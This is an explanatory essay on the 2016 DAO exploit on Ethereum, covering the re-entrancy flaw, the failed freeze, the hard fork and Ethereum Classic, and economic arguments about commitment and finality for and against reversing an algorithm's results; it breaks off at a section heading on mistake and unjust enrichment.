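# Being bound by what an algorithm does, and undoing it after an exploit

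## The DAO exploit of 2016 and what it means to be bound by code

People and organisations sometimes agree in advance to accept whatever an algorithm does. For example, a trading firm lets a program fill orders at prices the program computes. Two strangers lock money in software that will pay one of them if a flight lands late. A company lets an AI agent, a system that acts without approval of each step, make purchases on its behalf. Such arrangements are fast, and neither side has to rely on the other's good behaviour later.

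A characteristic failure of systems that bind people to an algorithm's results is the exploit, in which someone gains at others' expense by using the algorithm in a way that its code permits but its makers did not intend. The people who agreed to be bound must then either honour the result or undo it. Any act that undoes a completed result is a reversal. Their decision settles who keeps the money, and everyone else learns from it what to expect from similar systems, though many will have guessed the answer long before the exploit.

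Much of the later argument goes back to The DAO, an investment fund that existed only as software and lost about a third of its assets in June 2016.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and finality

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. Entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would visibly invalidate every later block. The computers follow shared rules to agree on which copy is correct, without a central registrar. The DAO ran on the Ethereum blockchain, where miners added new blocks in 2016. They competed to do so by spending computing power, a method called proof of work, and earned ether, Ethereum's currency, for each block they added.

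A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules. Every computer in the network runs the program on the same inputs and gets the same answer. Suppose two people each send ten ether to a contract that will pay all twenty to whichever of them guessed tomorrow's weather. The program can read only data on the chain, so it needs an outside source, called an oracle, to report the weather. A person who can falsify that report can collect the payout without changing the code. The exploit of The DAO is a simpler case than many that came later because it needed no oracle, and nobody disputed the facts that went into the program.

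A result is final once a system's ordinary rules offer no way to change it. Proof of work only approaches finality, because someone could in principle build a longer chain that leaves a payment out. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, calculated in *On Settlement Finality* (2016) that an attacker who has a quarter of the network's computing power and starts six blocks behind will catch up with probability (0.25/0.75)⁶, or about 0.0014, which is why exchanges commonly waited for six blocks before treating a payment as settled. Ethereum has since replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which holders of ether put up deposits and vote on blocks. Two rounds of voting now finalise a block, though Edgington, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, still calls the process relatively slow.

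People can also change the rules themselves. *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (Abraham, Buterin and Zanolini, 2025) distinguishes the finality that a protocol supplies from social finality, the shared belief that the community will not alter the chain's core properties, or will ignore anyone who tries. This belief was tested in 2010, when an attacker used an arithmetic bug to create some 186 billion bitcoin in a system designed to issue 21 million in total. The Bitcoin community discarded half a day of transactions to remove them. The paper argues that every technical guarantee holds only while this shared belief lasts, and that the belief grows firmer with time, so a community may discard an hour of history but is very unlikely to discard three months of it.

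### The fund and its terms

The DAO took its name from the phrase "decentralised autonomous organisation". It opened on 30 April 2016 with a 28-day sale in which anyone could buy tokens with ether. Token holders were to vote on contractors' funding proposals, and the code was to distribute any profits to the holders. The DAO had no board or management, only volunteer curators who checked contractors' identities. Christoph Jentzsch, of the German start-up Slock.it, wrote most of the program. The sale raised more than $150 million, or about 11.5 million ether, roughly a seventh of all ether then in existence.

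Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell University, explained in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) that investors could not withdraw from the fund directly. They had to "split", which meant creating a child DAO that ran the same code, moving their share into it, and waiting there for 27 days.

The fund's website made the program's code the whole agreement. Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* quotes the terms. Plain-English descriptions were for educational purposes only, and if they conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation." Buyers expressly agreed to everything in the code, and anyone who did not understand it was not supposed to buy. A list of risks followed, including bugs and "unforeseen attack vectors", such as attacks that use game theory rather than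 faulty cryptography.

This commitment is less complete than it looks. The clause refers to the "creation" of tokens, and it is unclear whether it also governs what happens when a holder leaves, although Bitcoin Magazine's lawyer thought the wording suggested that it did. Slock.it had also attached a notice to the same program on the code-sharing site GitHub, explaining that "contract" was a programming convention and that using the software did not in itself create a binding contract in any jurisdiction. Buyers had therefore agreed to contradictory terms, since the clause made the code their whole contract. Bitcoin Magazine answered "Maybe" to the question of whether any of these terms bound investors.

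The clause reflects the slogan "code is law". The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, and he meant it as a warning. He argued that the design of software constrains what people can do online as effectively as a statute does, so the public should care who writes it and with what values. Blockchain developers turned this description into a rule that whatever the code produces is the right result and nobody should overrule it. *'Code is law,' revisited, in new feature doc*, Blockworks' review of a 2025 documentary, quotes the Ethereum developer Fabian Vogelsteller on the drawback that if nobody owns a system, "there's no one who can fix it if something is broken."

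### The exploit

The flaw was in the order of three operations in The DAO's split function. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract can start the recipient's program before the payer's program has finished. A safe withdrawal therefore checks the holder's balance, sets it to zero, and then pays. The split function checked the balance, paid, and then set the balance to zero.

For example, a holder might have a claim to 10 ether and an account that is itself a program. She calls the split function, the check succeeds, and 10 ether leave the fund. Her program responds to the payment by calling the split function again. The ledger still shows a balance of 10, because the function sets it to zero only in its last step, which the first call has not reached, so another 10 ether leave. Twenty nested calls move 200 ether before they unwind and the balance drops to zero. While the fund was still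 being drained, Buterin (2016) described an attacker "collecting ether many times over in a single transaction" in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*.

Programmers already knew about the weakness, which they call re-entrancy. David Gerard, in *The DAO*, lists the public warnings: three researchers called for a moratorium on the fund on 27 May, the developer Peter Vessenes described this class of attack in a post on 9 June, and Slock.it's Stephan Tual published a post on 12 June whose title announced that no DAO funds were at risk. By 14 June programmers had proposed fixes, which were still waiting for the members' approval when the attack began on 17 June. The fund had no easy way to update its own code. The buyers had wanted a program that nobody could quietly change, but this also kept a known flaw from being fixed in time.

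The attacker took about 3.6 million ether. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) puts The DAO's holdings at around 15% of all ether and the affected part at around 30% of those holdings, or roughly 4.5% of all ether. Dollar figures for the loss vary from about $40 million to more than $60 million, mostly because ether's price was moving. The stolen ether was worth about $65 million at the valuation Bitcoin Magazine gives for the time of the attack, and about $46 million at the price on the day of the eventual fork.

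The attacker could not withdraw the ether immediately because it sat in a child DAO, subject to a waiting period of at least another 27 days or so. The same waiting period had made it hard for honest investors to get out. In the meantime, a volunteer group used the same flaw to drain other DAO funds before anybody hostile could. Fortune (2016) described the group as working "to, in essence, steal the money back." The group's transactions were of the same type as the attacker's and differed only in purpose, which a smart contract cannot check.

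A letter attributed to the attacker appeared on 18 June. A reader posting as substance investor on the mailing list nettime (2016), under the title *Ethereum*, reproduced it in full. The letter's writer claimed to have examined the code, found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and used it. The writer then quoted the fund's clause about the code prevailing, called any fork a "seizure of my legitimate and rightful ether", threatened to sue those who took part, and predicted that a fork would permanently ruin confidence in Ethereum. The letter may well be a hoax. CryptoCoinsNews reported Buterin's remark that the cryptographic signature "looks shady", and Gerard thinks it was probably trolling. But the argument does not depend on who wrote it, because it rests on a literal reading of the fund's terms.

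Sirer, who had no stake in defending the attacker, partly agreed. He wrote that calling something a hack requires a specification of the wanted behaviour, and The DAO had none beyond the program itself, which had hardly any comments. He was sure that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it without embarrassment. Two days after the attack, Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, offered the opposite definition, that theft from a smart contract is a gap between implementation and intent. If the two never differed, every "theft" would be a donation. He conceded that intent is hard to pin down, and borrowed the explanation from AI safety research, where writers had argued that human values are too complex to state in full and that a powerful optimiser will find the cases the statement missed. A contract's author who tries to write down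 "fairness" faces the same problem.

Sirer is right that nobody had written the intent down, but it is not hard to infer here, since hardly anyone buys a share in a fund believing that another holder is allowed to withdraw the same share twenty times. The inference is much weaker when an exploit consists of clever trading. Buterin's list of bugs included a category for weaknesses so subtle that people debate whether they are bugs, and he listed The DAO there as well as listing its plain re-entrancy flaw.

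### Do nothing, freeze or reverse

Ethereum's users had about a month to decide what to do. Doing nothing would have kept the promise that the code is final, but it would also have let whoever drained the DAO keep some 4.5% of the currency. The two alternatives were both forks, in which a chain's operators together adopt a change to its rules or history. A soft fork only tightens the rules, so older software still accepts the new blocks, and a majority of miners can carry it out on their own. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbade, so anyone who doesn't update stays on a separate chain.

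Developers tried the freeze first. Buterin had proposed it on the day of the attack and stressed that it would roll nothing back. Miners would instead treat as invalid any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. Péter Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, announced software that let miners vote on the idea through the gas limit, a cap on computation per block that miners can raise or lower slightly. If the cap stood at or below 4 million at block 1,800,000, the freeze would take effect and a few approved accounts could retrieve the ether for its previous owners. Miners who did not update counted as voting against. The freeze would also have locked every child DAO, including those that investors had created legitimately, until a later patch let them out.

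The freeze also invited bribery. According to CryptoCoinsNews, a self-described intermediary of the attackers promised that a million ether and 100 bitcoin would go to miners who opposed it. Nobody established that the offer was real, and the freeze failed for a different reason. On 28 June, Felix Lange's *Security Alert* (2016) announced a flaw in it. A miner had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO. If it did, the miner had to discard it and received no fee. An attacker could therefore clog the network for free by sending long computations that ended with a call to The DAO. A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same problem arises whenever a majority of miners tries to exclude transactions because of what they do when executed. Ethereum had no other way to freeze anything, so the remaining options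 were the hard fork and doing nothing.

Jeffrey Wilcke's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) set out the proposal on 15 July. At block 1,920,000, all ether in The DAO, its children and their side accounts would move to a new contract whose only purpose was to let token holders withdraw one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Wilcke wrote that there was no right decision and that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide. An online poll, carbonvote, would set only the default option in Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software.

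Carbonvote weighted votes by the amount of ether held, so a holder with a thousand ether had a thousand times the weight of a holder with one. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28% of the vote was in favour and asks what became of the other 12.72%. Turnout was very low, at only about 5% of all ether.

Miners held their own polls. In the poll at Ethpool, a group of miners who shared their earnings, votes were weighted by computing power, and 65% opposed the fork. The pool supported the fork anyway. Its operators explained that every other major pool was going to follow the new chain, and that they would not risk their miners' income on blocks the rest of the network would probably discard.

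The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that block 1,920,000 had carried out an "irregular state change", moving about 12 million ether to the recovery contract from the attacker's child DAO and the one the volunteers had used. Roughly 85% of miners followed the fork. CoinDesk counted 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, and by then investors had taken back about 43% of the money.

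The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* specifies the fork as a transfer of ether from a list of accounts into the refund contract. The fork took away what the attacker had gained but left every past transaction on the ledger, including the attacker's. Popular accounts often get this wrong. Fortune called it a full rollback, and *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* has Ethereum going back to the moment before the hack. A rollback to 17 June would have cancelled a month of payments among people with no connection to the fund. Although the fork was narrower than that, it still belongs with the network-wide measures in the classification of emergency measures in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026). A whole community has to coordinate such measures, and here all of Ethereum had to change its rules to repair one application. This took 33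 days, and the ether would have been gone long before then without the lock on the child DAO.

A minority rejected the fork and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, confirmed that anyone who had owned ether before block 1,920,000 now owned coins on both chains, and that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked one. The exploit was not reversed on the old chain, and a Reddit thread of 25 July, which Gerard cites, reported that the attacker had withdrawn everything there. Both chains still operate in 2026, but they have fared very differently.

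It is debatable how far "the community" made this decision. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) judges it a rapid emergency intervention by a small group of technically and economically influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by adopting it. The poll supports that reading, since the votes represented so little ether. Adoption by 85% of miners is better evidence of consent, but Ethpool shows how much of that adoption could have come from expectations about what others would do. Dissenters could still keep their old coins and continue under the old rules, an option few political minorities have.

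### Commitment, output, exploit, choice

The DAO's history falls into four stages, and the same stages recur with trading systems, automated judges and AI agents.

First, people announce that they will accept what the algorithm does, as the buyers of DAO tokens did in May 2016. The algorithm then runs and produces results that people rely on, such as the ordinary splits by which some investors left. Then somebody exploits it by producing an output through a route nobody intended. At the level of the code, this looks like any other output, which is why the fund's software carried out the attacker's calls just as it did everyone else's. Finally, people choose whether to honour the result or undo it.

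Buterin, one of the people best placed to know, regarded reversal by hard fork as an option from the start, and anyone who read him could take that into account. He published his essay on finality on 9 May 2016, nine days into the token sale and more than five weeks before the attack. For assets that exist only on a chain, he wrote, "the only recourse is a community-driven hard fork." On the day of the attack, he advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into a single contract for the time being, except in systems that the community could easily fork if a bug emerged.

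A buyer who thought Ethereum would never abandon a fund holding a seventh of its currency had less reason to read the code. An attacker had to discount the prize by the chance of losing it. If reversal is 75% likely, 3.6 million ether are worth 0.9 million in expectation, before any bribes or legal costs. The letter, whoever wrote it, was an attempt to make a fork less likely by making it look ruinous.

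The commitment also didn't bind the people who could undo the outcome. Precommitting means publicly giving up, in advance, the freedom to choose differently later. The token holders had arguably done this, but they had no power to reverse anything on their own. The miners, developers and ether holders who did have that power had never agreed to the fund's terms.

This case and those that followed have produced three positions on what should happen after an exploit. The first is to let the result stand, because a promise to accept an algorithm's output means little if it lapses whenever the output hurts. The second is to undo what nobody agreed to, because people accept an algorithm for a purpose and don't agree to results that defeat that purpose. The third is to allow a named person or body to pause, freeze or reverse results, within limits that everyone can read before they join. The lawyer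 of a university research group argued for this in the week of the attack, saying that smart contracts need "escape hatches", in a piece listed among Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016).

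## The case for letting the output stand

The strictest of the three positions is never to undo a result, even one that clearly no one intended. Its defenders can admit that this is hard on whoever loses the money. Their argument is about how people decide beforehand whether to lend, build or sign, when they have to guess what others will do later. Economists worked out most of this argument long before blockchains existed, while writing about house sales, wage talks and dams.

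### Why giving up a choice can pay

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and a seller who knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but merely saying that he won't go higher wouldn't convince the seller. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse.

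In this story the buyer's gain is the seller's loss, but a promise can benefit both sides. Schelling's example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract. Defenders of finality see smart contracts the same way. A person who locks money in one gives up the power to withhold payment later, which makes other people willing to deal with them.

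Schelling also gives a reason for making the rule absolute. He observed that commitments hold best when they rest on a principle, because it is hard to stand firm at one point on a continuous scale. A union, for example, can hardly refuse to move from exactly $2.07½ an hour. He added that any room for judgement weakens a threat, because both sides will want to use that room when the time comes. "Never reverse" is a principle that leaves no such room, whereas "reverse only large and obvious thefts" would lead to an argument about what counts as large and obvious every time someone lost money.

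### Time inconsistency

Schelling's house buyer wants to limit his own choices. People who can reverse a result usually want to stay free to do so, and they may have excellent motives. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why good motives do not solve the problem. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government announces that it will build no dams. People who believed this would live elsewhere, but they can work out what the government will prefer once the houses are up, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce beforehand but its maker will want to abandon it later.

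The paper proves the point with two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and S the value of the whole outcome to society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best will choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The plan that is best overall has to meet a longer condition:

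∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term measures how expecting the later policy changed what people did earlier. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so the government leaves the term out. It can do this without being short-sighted or, as Kydland and Prescott put it, "stupid or evil".

People who can reverse an exploit face a problem similar to that of a government deciding whether to protect houses already built on a flood plain. Once the money has been taken, returning it may well be the best choice available. But depositors who expect a rescue will put more money into code that nobody has checked properly. Defenders of strict finality conclude that rescues must be made impossible. Kydland and Prescott made a weaker recommendation, for simple rules that would be slow to change "in all but emergency situations", though the victims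 of a large exploit will always see it as an emergency.

### The hold-up problem

Private parties face the same difficulty, which economists call hold-up. One side spends money that is useful only within the relationship, and the other side then demands better terms. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) discusses a well-known American case in which the Alaska Packers Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon, and shipped them to its cannery in Alaska. Once there, the fishermen refused to work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company agreed and later fought the increase in court.

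Suppose a supplier must spend 40 to make a part that is worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. They agree on a price of 60, but nothing holds the buyer to it. Once the supplier has spent the 40, the buyer offers only 30. The supplier accepts, because 30 is better than a useless part, and loses 10. A supplier who expects this won't make the part, so both sides end with zero.

If the buyer locks 60 in a smart contract that pays the supplier on delivery, the supplier invests and makes a profit of 20. The buyer gets a part worth 100 for 60, a gain of 40, even though the buyer is the one who gave up a choice.

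Next, suppose that somebody can reverse payments and, with probability r, wrongly takes back money that the supplier has earned, while the buyer keeps the part. The supplier now expects to receive 60(1 − r) and still has to spend 40. Investing makes sense only if

60(1 − r) ≥ 40, which means r ≤ 1/3.

At r = 0.2, the supplier's expected profit drops from 20 to 8. At r = 0.4, the supplier expects to lose 4 and stays out, so the 60 of value the deal would have created is lost.

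The limit of one third depends on the price. At a price of 80, the supplier could bear a reversal risk of up to one half. If reversals were random, the two sides could therefore allow for them when they agreed on a price. But a buyer who can ask for a reversal has an interest in getting one, and has more reason to dispute a larger payment. So r is likely to rise with the price, and a higher price will protect the supplier less than the formula suggests.

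Only wrongful reversals do this damage. If the person with the power took money back only from suppliers who had delivered nothing, r would be zero and honest suppliers would have nothing to fear. The case for never reversing therefore depends on the claim that some reversals will be mistaken, and the Alaskan dispute gives that claim some support. The trial court sided with the fishermen and the appeals court with the company. Holden and Malani cite later research showing that the courts did not fully understand the facts, some of which pointed to hold-up and others to a real change in the fishermen's circumstances.

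Ordinary contracts can include liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that a party owes for breaking the agreement. Holden and Malani note that the parties often have reason to renegotiate the sum once somebody owes it, and that courts may refuse to enforce a sum larger than the actual loss, even though a larger sum would bind the parties more strongly. They argue that smart contracts can impose penalties that the parties cannot renegotiate and courts cannot block. They doubt that governments would ban this use, because both parties want the terms when they sign and only one regrets them afterwards. Both had been consultants to a blockchain start-up. Their claim about courts is too strong, because a judge who cannot alter the ledger can still order whoever received the penalty to pay it back.

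### Smart contracts as moves in a game

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) presents a general model of this kind of commitment. It represents a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player, who picks a branch, and each end point lists what every player receives. If everyone can see all earlier moves, one can solve the game backwards, starting with what a self-interested player would do at the last choice. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player would gain by deviating at any point in the tree, including points that play never reaches.

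In the supplier's game, the supplier first decides whether to invest. If it invests, the buyer then pays 60 or 30. The payoffs, with the supplier's first, are (0, 0) for no investment, (20, 40) for a payment of 60 and (−10, 70) for a payment of 30. The buyer prefers 70 to 40, so it would pay 30. The supplier foresees this and does not invest, because it prefers 0 to −10.

The model represents a smart contract as a cut, which removes branches from its owner's part of the game tree. Other players care only about which moves a program leaves open to its owner, so two programs count as the same if they rule out the same branches. Owners may cut any of their own branches as long as play can still reach an end point from everywhere that remains, but they must make the same cut in any two situations they could not tell apart.

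Deploying a contract is itself a move. To find the best contract, one draws the game that would remain after each permitted cut, joins these games under a new first move, in which the contract's owner chooses among them, and solves the enlarged tree backwards. If the buyer cuts nothing, the outcome is (0, 0). The buyer therefore cuts the branch "pay 30", because the supplier can then count on 60 and invests, and the outcome is (20, 40).

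With one contract, the model gives the same result as a Stackelberg game. In the game, which Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, a dominant firm commits to a plan and its rival then responds as best it can. The two are equivalent because every plan a leader might announce corresponds to a cut that removes all the branches the plan does not use, so choosing a cut is the same problem as choosing a plan. Committing first favors the leader. A buyer who could lock in any price would choose 41, or whatever is just enough to persuade the supplier to invest, so a price of 60 needs another explanation, such as competition among buyers.

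When both players have contracts, the one who goes first has more power to commit. The model expands the second player's contract first, which produces a larger tree with a separate branch for every contract that player might deploy. The first player then cuts this tree and may cut it differently in each branch. In effect, the first player announces, "If you deploy that contract I will do this, and if you deploy any other I will do that." Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game, because the leader commits to a response to each of the follower's strategies and can punish the follower for choosing one the leader doesn't want.

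Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also showed that, if players can see all earlier moves, such games can be solved quickly with two contracts but are intractable in general with an unlimited number. This is a problem for the strict position, which holds people to consequences that nobody could have worked out in advance in a large system.

### Whether others can see the commitment, and whether it lasts

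A commitment changes other people's behaviour only if they know about it. If the supplier cannot check that the buyer has locked up 60, the supplier will not invest. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a secret contract between a principal and an agent cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes (those from which nobody gains by deviating alone) as long as two conditions hold. The principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do the job properly. The intuition is that a rival cannot respond to instructions it never sees. Anyone can check a commitment in a smart contract on a public blockchain by reading its code and balance, but outsiders cannot check a rule inside a company's private software.

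Renegotiation is harder to rule out. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that a commitment works by requiring its maker to do something they would regret, at a point that play is not supposed to reach. If play does reach it, the maker and the other party to the contract can both gain by renegotiating. Outsiders foresee this, so a contract that its parties can renegotiate without friction has no strategic effect. Some effect may survive if the other party cannot observe what happened earlier in the game, because that party cannot tell whether a new offer is a good one and may refuse it. They show that this is enough to preserve the commitment in a simple bargaining game, but not in a game where two players want to coordinate and disagree about how.

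Schelling had noticed the same weakness in his buyer's bet. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so the bet mainly moves the negotiation to somebody who may be harder to reach. A smart contract moves it to whoever can change the ledger. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that negotiating with them all would be impractical, or using institutions whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Defenders of finality can say that a large blockchain offers both protections, and they are partly right, because thousands of independent operators are hard to buy off one by one. But in 2016 most of Ethereum's miners together adopted a change to the ledger within about a month of the exploit.

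### Threats that nobody can call off

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, define an absolute commitment as one that its maker cannot revoke and that can depend on other players' commitments. In their simplest example, one player chooses whether to hand over a coin, and the other then chooses whether to destroy them both. Without commitments, the threat of destruction is not believable, so the first player keeps the coin. If the second player commits to a program that will destroy them both unless the coin is handed over, the first player hands it over. Landis and Schwartzbach call this a Stackelberg attack, and they call a game Stackelberg resilient if such commitments, made in any order, leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged.

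They then examined two published designs for escrow, in which a smart contract holds the buyer's money until a sale is complete. In the first design, which is for digital goods, the seller publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and both sides put up a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the delivered file with the fingerprint, and a buyer who disputed falsely loses their deposit.

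Suppose a file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. The seller first commits to sending the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who refuses gets the wrong file and a refund, and ends with zero. A buyer who complies gets the right file, loses the deposit by disputing it, and ends with 100 − 60 − 20 = 20. The buyer does better by complying, and so disputes a correct delivery.

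The seller earns no more from this attack than from an honest sale, so only a seller who likes to do harm when it costs nothing would attempt it. In the second design, an oracle settles disputes and sometimes gets them wrong. A false dispute might then cost the seller money, which removes the reason to force one. Landis and Schwartzbach proved this design resilient.

Other attacks pay better. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) compares the operators who add blocks to a chain to popsicle vendors along a boardwalk. Suppose a customer values a popsicle at 1, and this value drops by a tenth with each vendor the customer walks past. Competition then limits the first vendor to a price of 0.1. But the first vendor can deploy a contract that gives popsicles away if any rival commits to a price below 1. Rivals then earn nothing by undercutting, so the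 customer pays the full 1. Landis and Schwartzbach judged that nobody could carry out this attack at the time, partly because blockchains supported too limited a set of instructions.

Cruder automated threats are already common. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. It also describes a commitment that leaves all of Ethereum's users better off at the expense of its miners, so such commitments do not always favour the strong.

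Defenders of finality reply, also drawing on Schelling, that nobody gains by threatening someone who cannot comply. Yale instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from pressure by students, and some trucks carried a sign saying that the driver could not control the lock. Anyone with the power to reverse transactions is an obvious target for threats and bribes, so finality is a good way to protect the people who run a ledger. It protects users less, because they can always comply with a threat by paying. The better answer for them is to choose designs that resist such attacks, like the second escrow.

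### When both sides are bound

Two parties can also commit themselves at the same time. Schelling imagined people bargaining by letter, with each letter binding its writer once it is signed. If the letters cross in the post, both writers are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

The game of chicken illustrates the danger. Two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 10 and the other gains 10. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each loses 100. The first driver to visibly lock the steering wheel will win, since the other can then only swerve or crash.

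But suppose that each driver must decide whether to lock the wheel before seeing the other's choice, and that a driver who keeps control always swerves. If the other driver locks with probability q, locking is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q on average and keeping control is worth −10q. These are equal at q = 0.1, so in equilibrium each driver locks one time in ten. Both lock in one encounter in a hundred, and then neither can prevent the crash.

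An override that softened the crash would help in that hundredth case, but a defender of finality will ask how it affects the other ninety-nine. If a rescue cuts the loss from 100 to 20, each driver locks the wheel half the time (q = 0.5). Drivers now crash in one encounter out of four, and the average result for each falls from −1 to −5. The partial rescue leaves both worse off because it makes them more willing to lock the wheel. A rescue that removed the loss entirely would leave both better off than a partial rescue or none, so this argument does not count against every override. It also assumes that drivers lock their wheels on purpose. When two programs collide because of a bug, nobody was weighing the loss from a crash, and a rescue just saves money.

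Defenders can add that a single blockchain puts contracts in order and lets everyone read the earlier ones, so the second party can usually see that the first has already committed. A program can even bind its owner only if nobody else has committed first. Two parties can still commit without knowing about each other if they use separate systems or act at nearly the same moment.

### Whether the argument covers the exploiter

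The supplier spent 40 because the contract would pay 60, and the buyer wanted the supplier to make that investment. An exploiter has made nothing the other side wanted, so taking back the gains discourages no useful investment. The hold-up argument therefore doesn't give an exploiter the kind of claim the supplier has.

Defenders of the strict rule have to argue that taking back an exploiter's gains always raises r for everyone else. This could happen through honest mistakes, as in the Alaskan case, or because people who have granted one reversal find it harder to refuse the next. How much r rises is a factual question, and small increases do little harm in the example. If one honest payment in twenty were wrongly reversed, the supplier would expect a profit of 17 instead of 20 and would still make the part.

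## The case for undoing results nobody agreed to

The supplier in the earlier example has a claim to the 60 because the buyer agreed to pay that much for the part. The software that releases the money only carries out their agreement. People who favour undoing exploits start from the difference between a bargain and the program that records it. They argue that any record can be wrong, and that someone who gains from an error in it has no better claim to the money than a customer whose bank mistakenly adds a zero to a deposit.

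### No program covers every event

Suppose the smart contract pays the supplier when a courier's database shows a delivery. A technician at the courier company enters a fake delivery to test the system, and the contract pays for a part that the supplier never made. The buyer and the supplier did not choose this result, because neither had thought of the possibility.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties should do in every event that could matter to them. All real contracts are incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything and writing down even the foreseeable cases would take too long. When something happens that a written contract does not cover, the parties negotiate, or a judge works out what their agreement implies. A program instead keeps running and produces some result for every input it accepts, including inputs its programmers never considered,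 so it is hard to tell whether they chose a result or overlooked the case.

Parties also leave terms vague on purpose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2018) describes two benefits. Courts gradually give vague terms a stable meaning that everyone can use in later contracts, and business partners who trust each other can waive a term to preserve the relationship. A buyer who has dealt with a supplier for years will usually overlook a delivery that is a day late, but a program with a strict deadline will return the buyer's money.

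### The meaning of code depends on people

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, disputes the claim that code, unlike English, has one exact meaning. A defender of finality could accept all this and still use that claim to argue that the parties at least know what they signed. Grimmelmann begins with an American lawsuit over the word "chicken". The buyer took it to mean young birds fit for broiling, and the seller took it to mean any chicken. The court considered dictionaries, trade usage and market prices and found evidence on both sides.

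Programming languages have this problem too. The expression 3/2 gives 1 in Python 2.7 and 1.5 in Python 3.7, because the developers changed what the slash does. Each answer is exact once everybody knows which version applies, but only the people who write and run Python can settle that. Blockchains depend on the same kind of agreement, since users who adopt new software can change what an existing program does.

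Grimmelmann's main example is the DAO. Its terms referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", but after the fork that phrase could refer to either of two chains. In his account, the meaning of ordinary words drifts slowly, while the meaning of code on a blockchain stays fixed for long periods and then shifts suddenly in "occasional earthquakes".

This defeats the idea that code can replace human judgement. It does less to show that The DAO's investors deserved their money back. On the day of the attack there was only one Ethereum, and every computer on it agreed about the result of the attacker's calls. The ambiguity appeared because people undid that result, so it cannot be their reason for undoing it. Grimmelmann claims only that perfect clarity is impossible, and he accepts that smart contracts can be useful without being perfect.

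The case for reversal therefore also requires that a human reader's understanding of the code count for more than what the machine did. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, took this step in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021). It proposed that courts ask what a "reasonable coder", someone who knows the programming language, would understand the code to instruct the computer to do. For example, Bob's program is supposed to send Alice 10 ether every week, but an unforeseen upgrade to the language makes it send only five in the third week. If code means whatever it does, Alice has no complaint. Under the reasonable coder test, she can argue that Bob still owes her five, and he could pay them without anybody altering the ledger.

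The test has an exception. If the parties' terms are in low-level code that no human can read, the Law Commission accepts that the code means what it does. It expects this to be rare, because people normally agree to the readable source code. But The DAO's terms pointed to the code at an address on the blockchain, where Ethereum runs low-level bytecode, so a lawyer for the attacker could have argued that the exception applied.

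### Mistake and unjust enrichment

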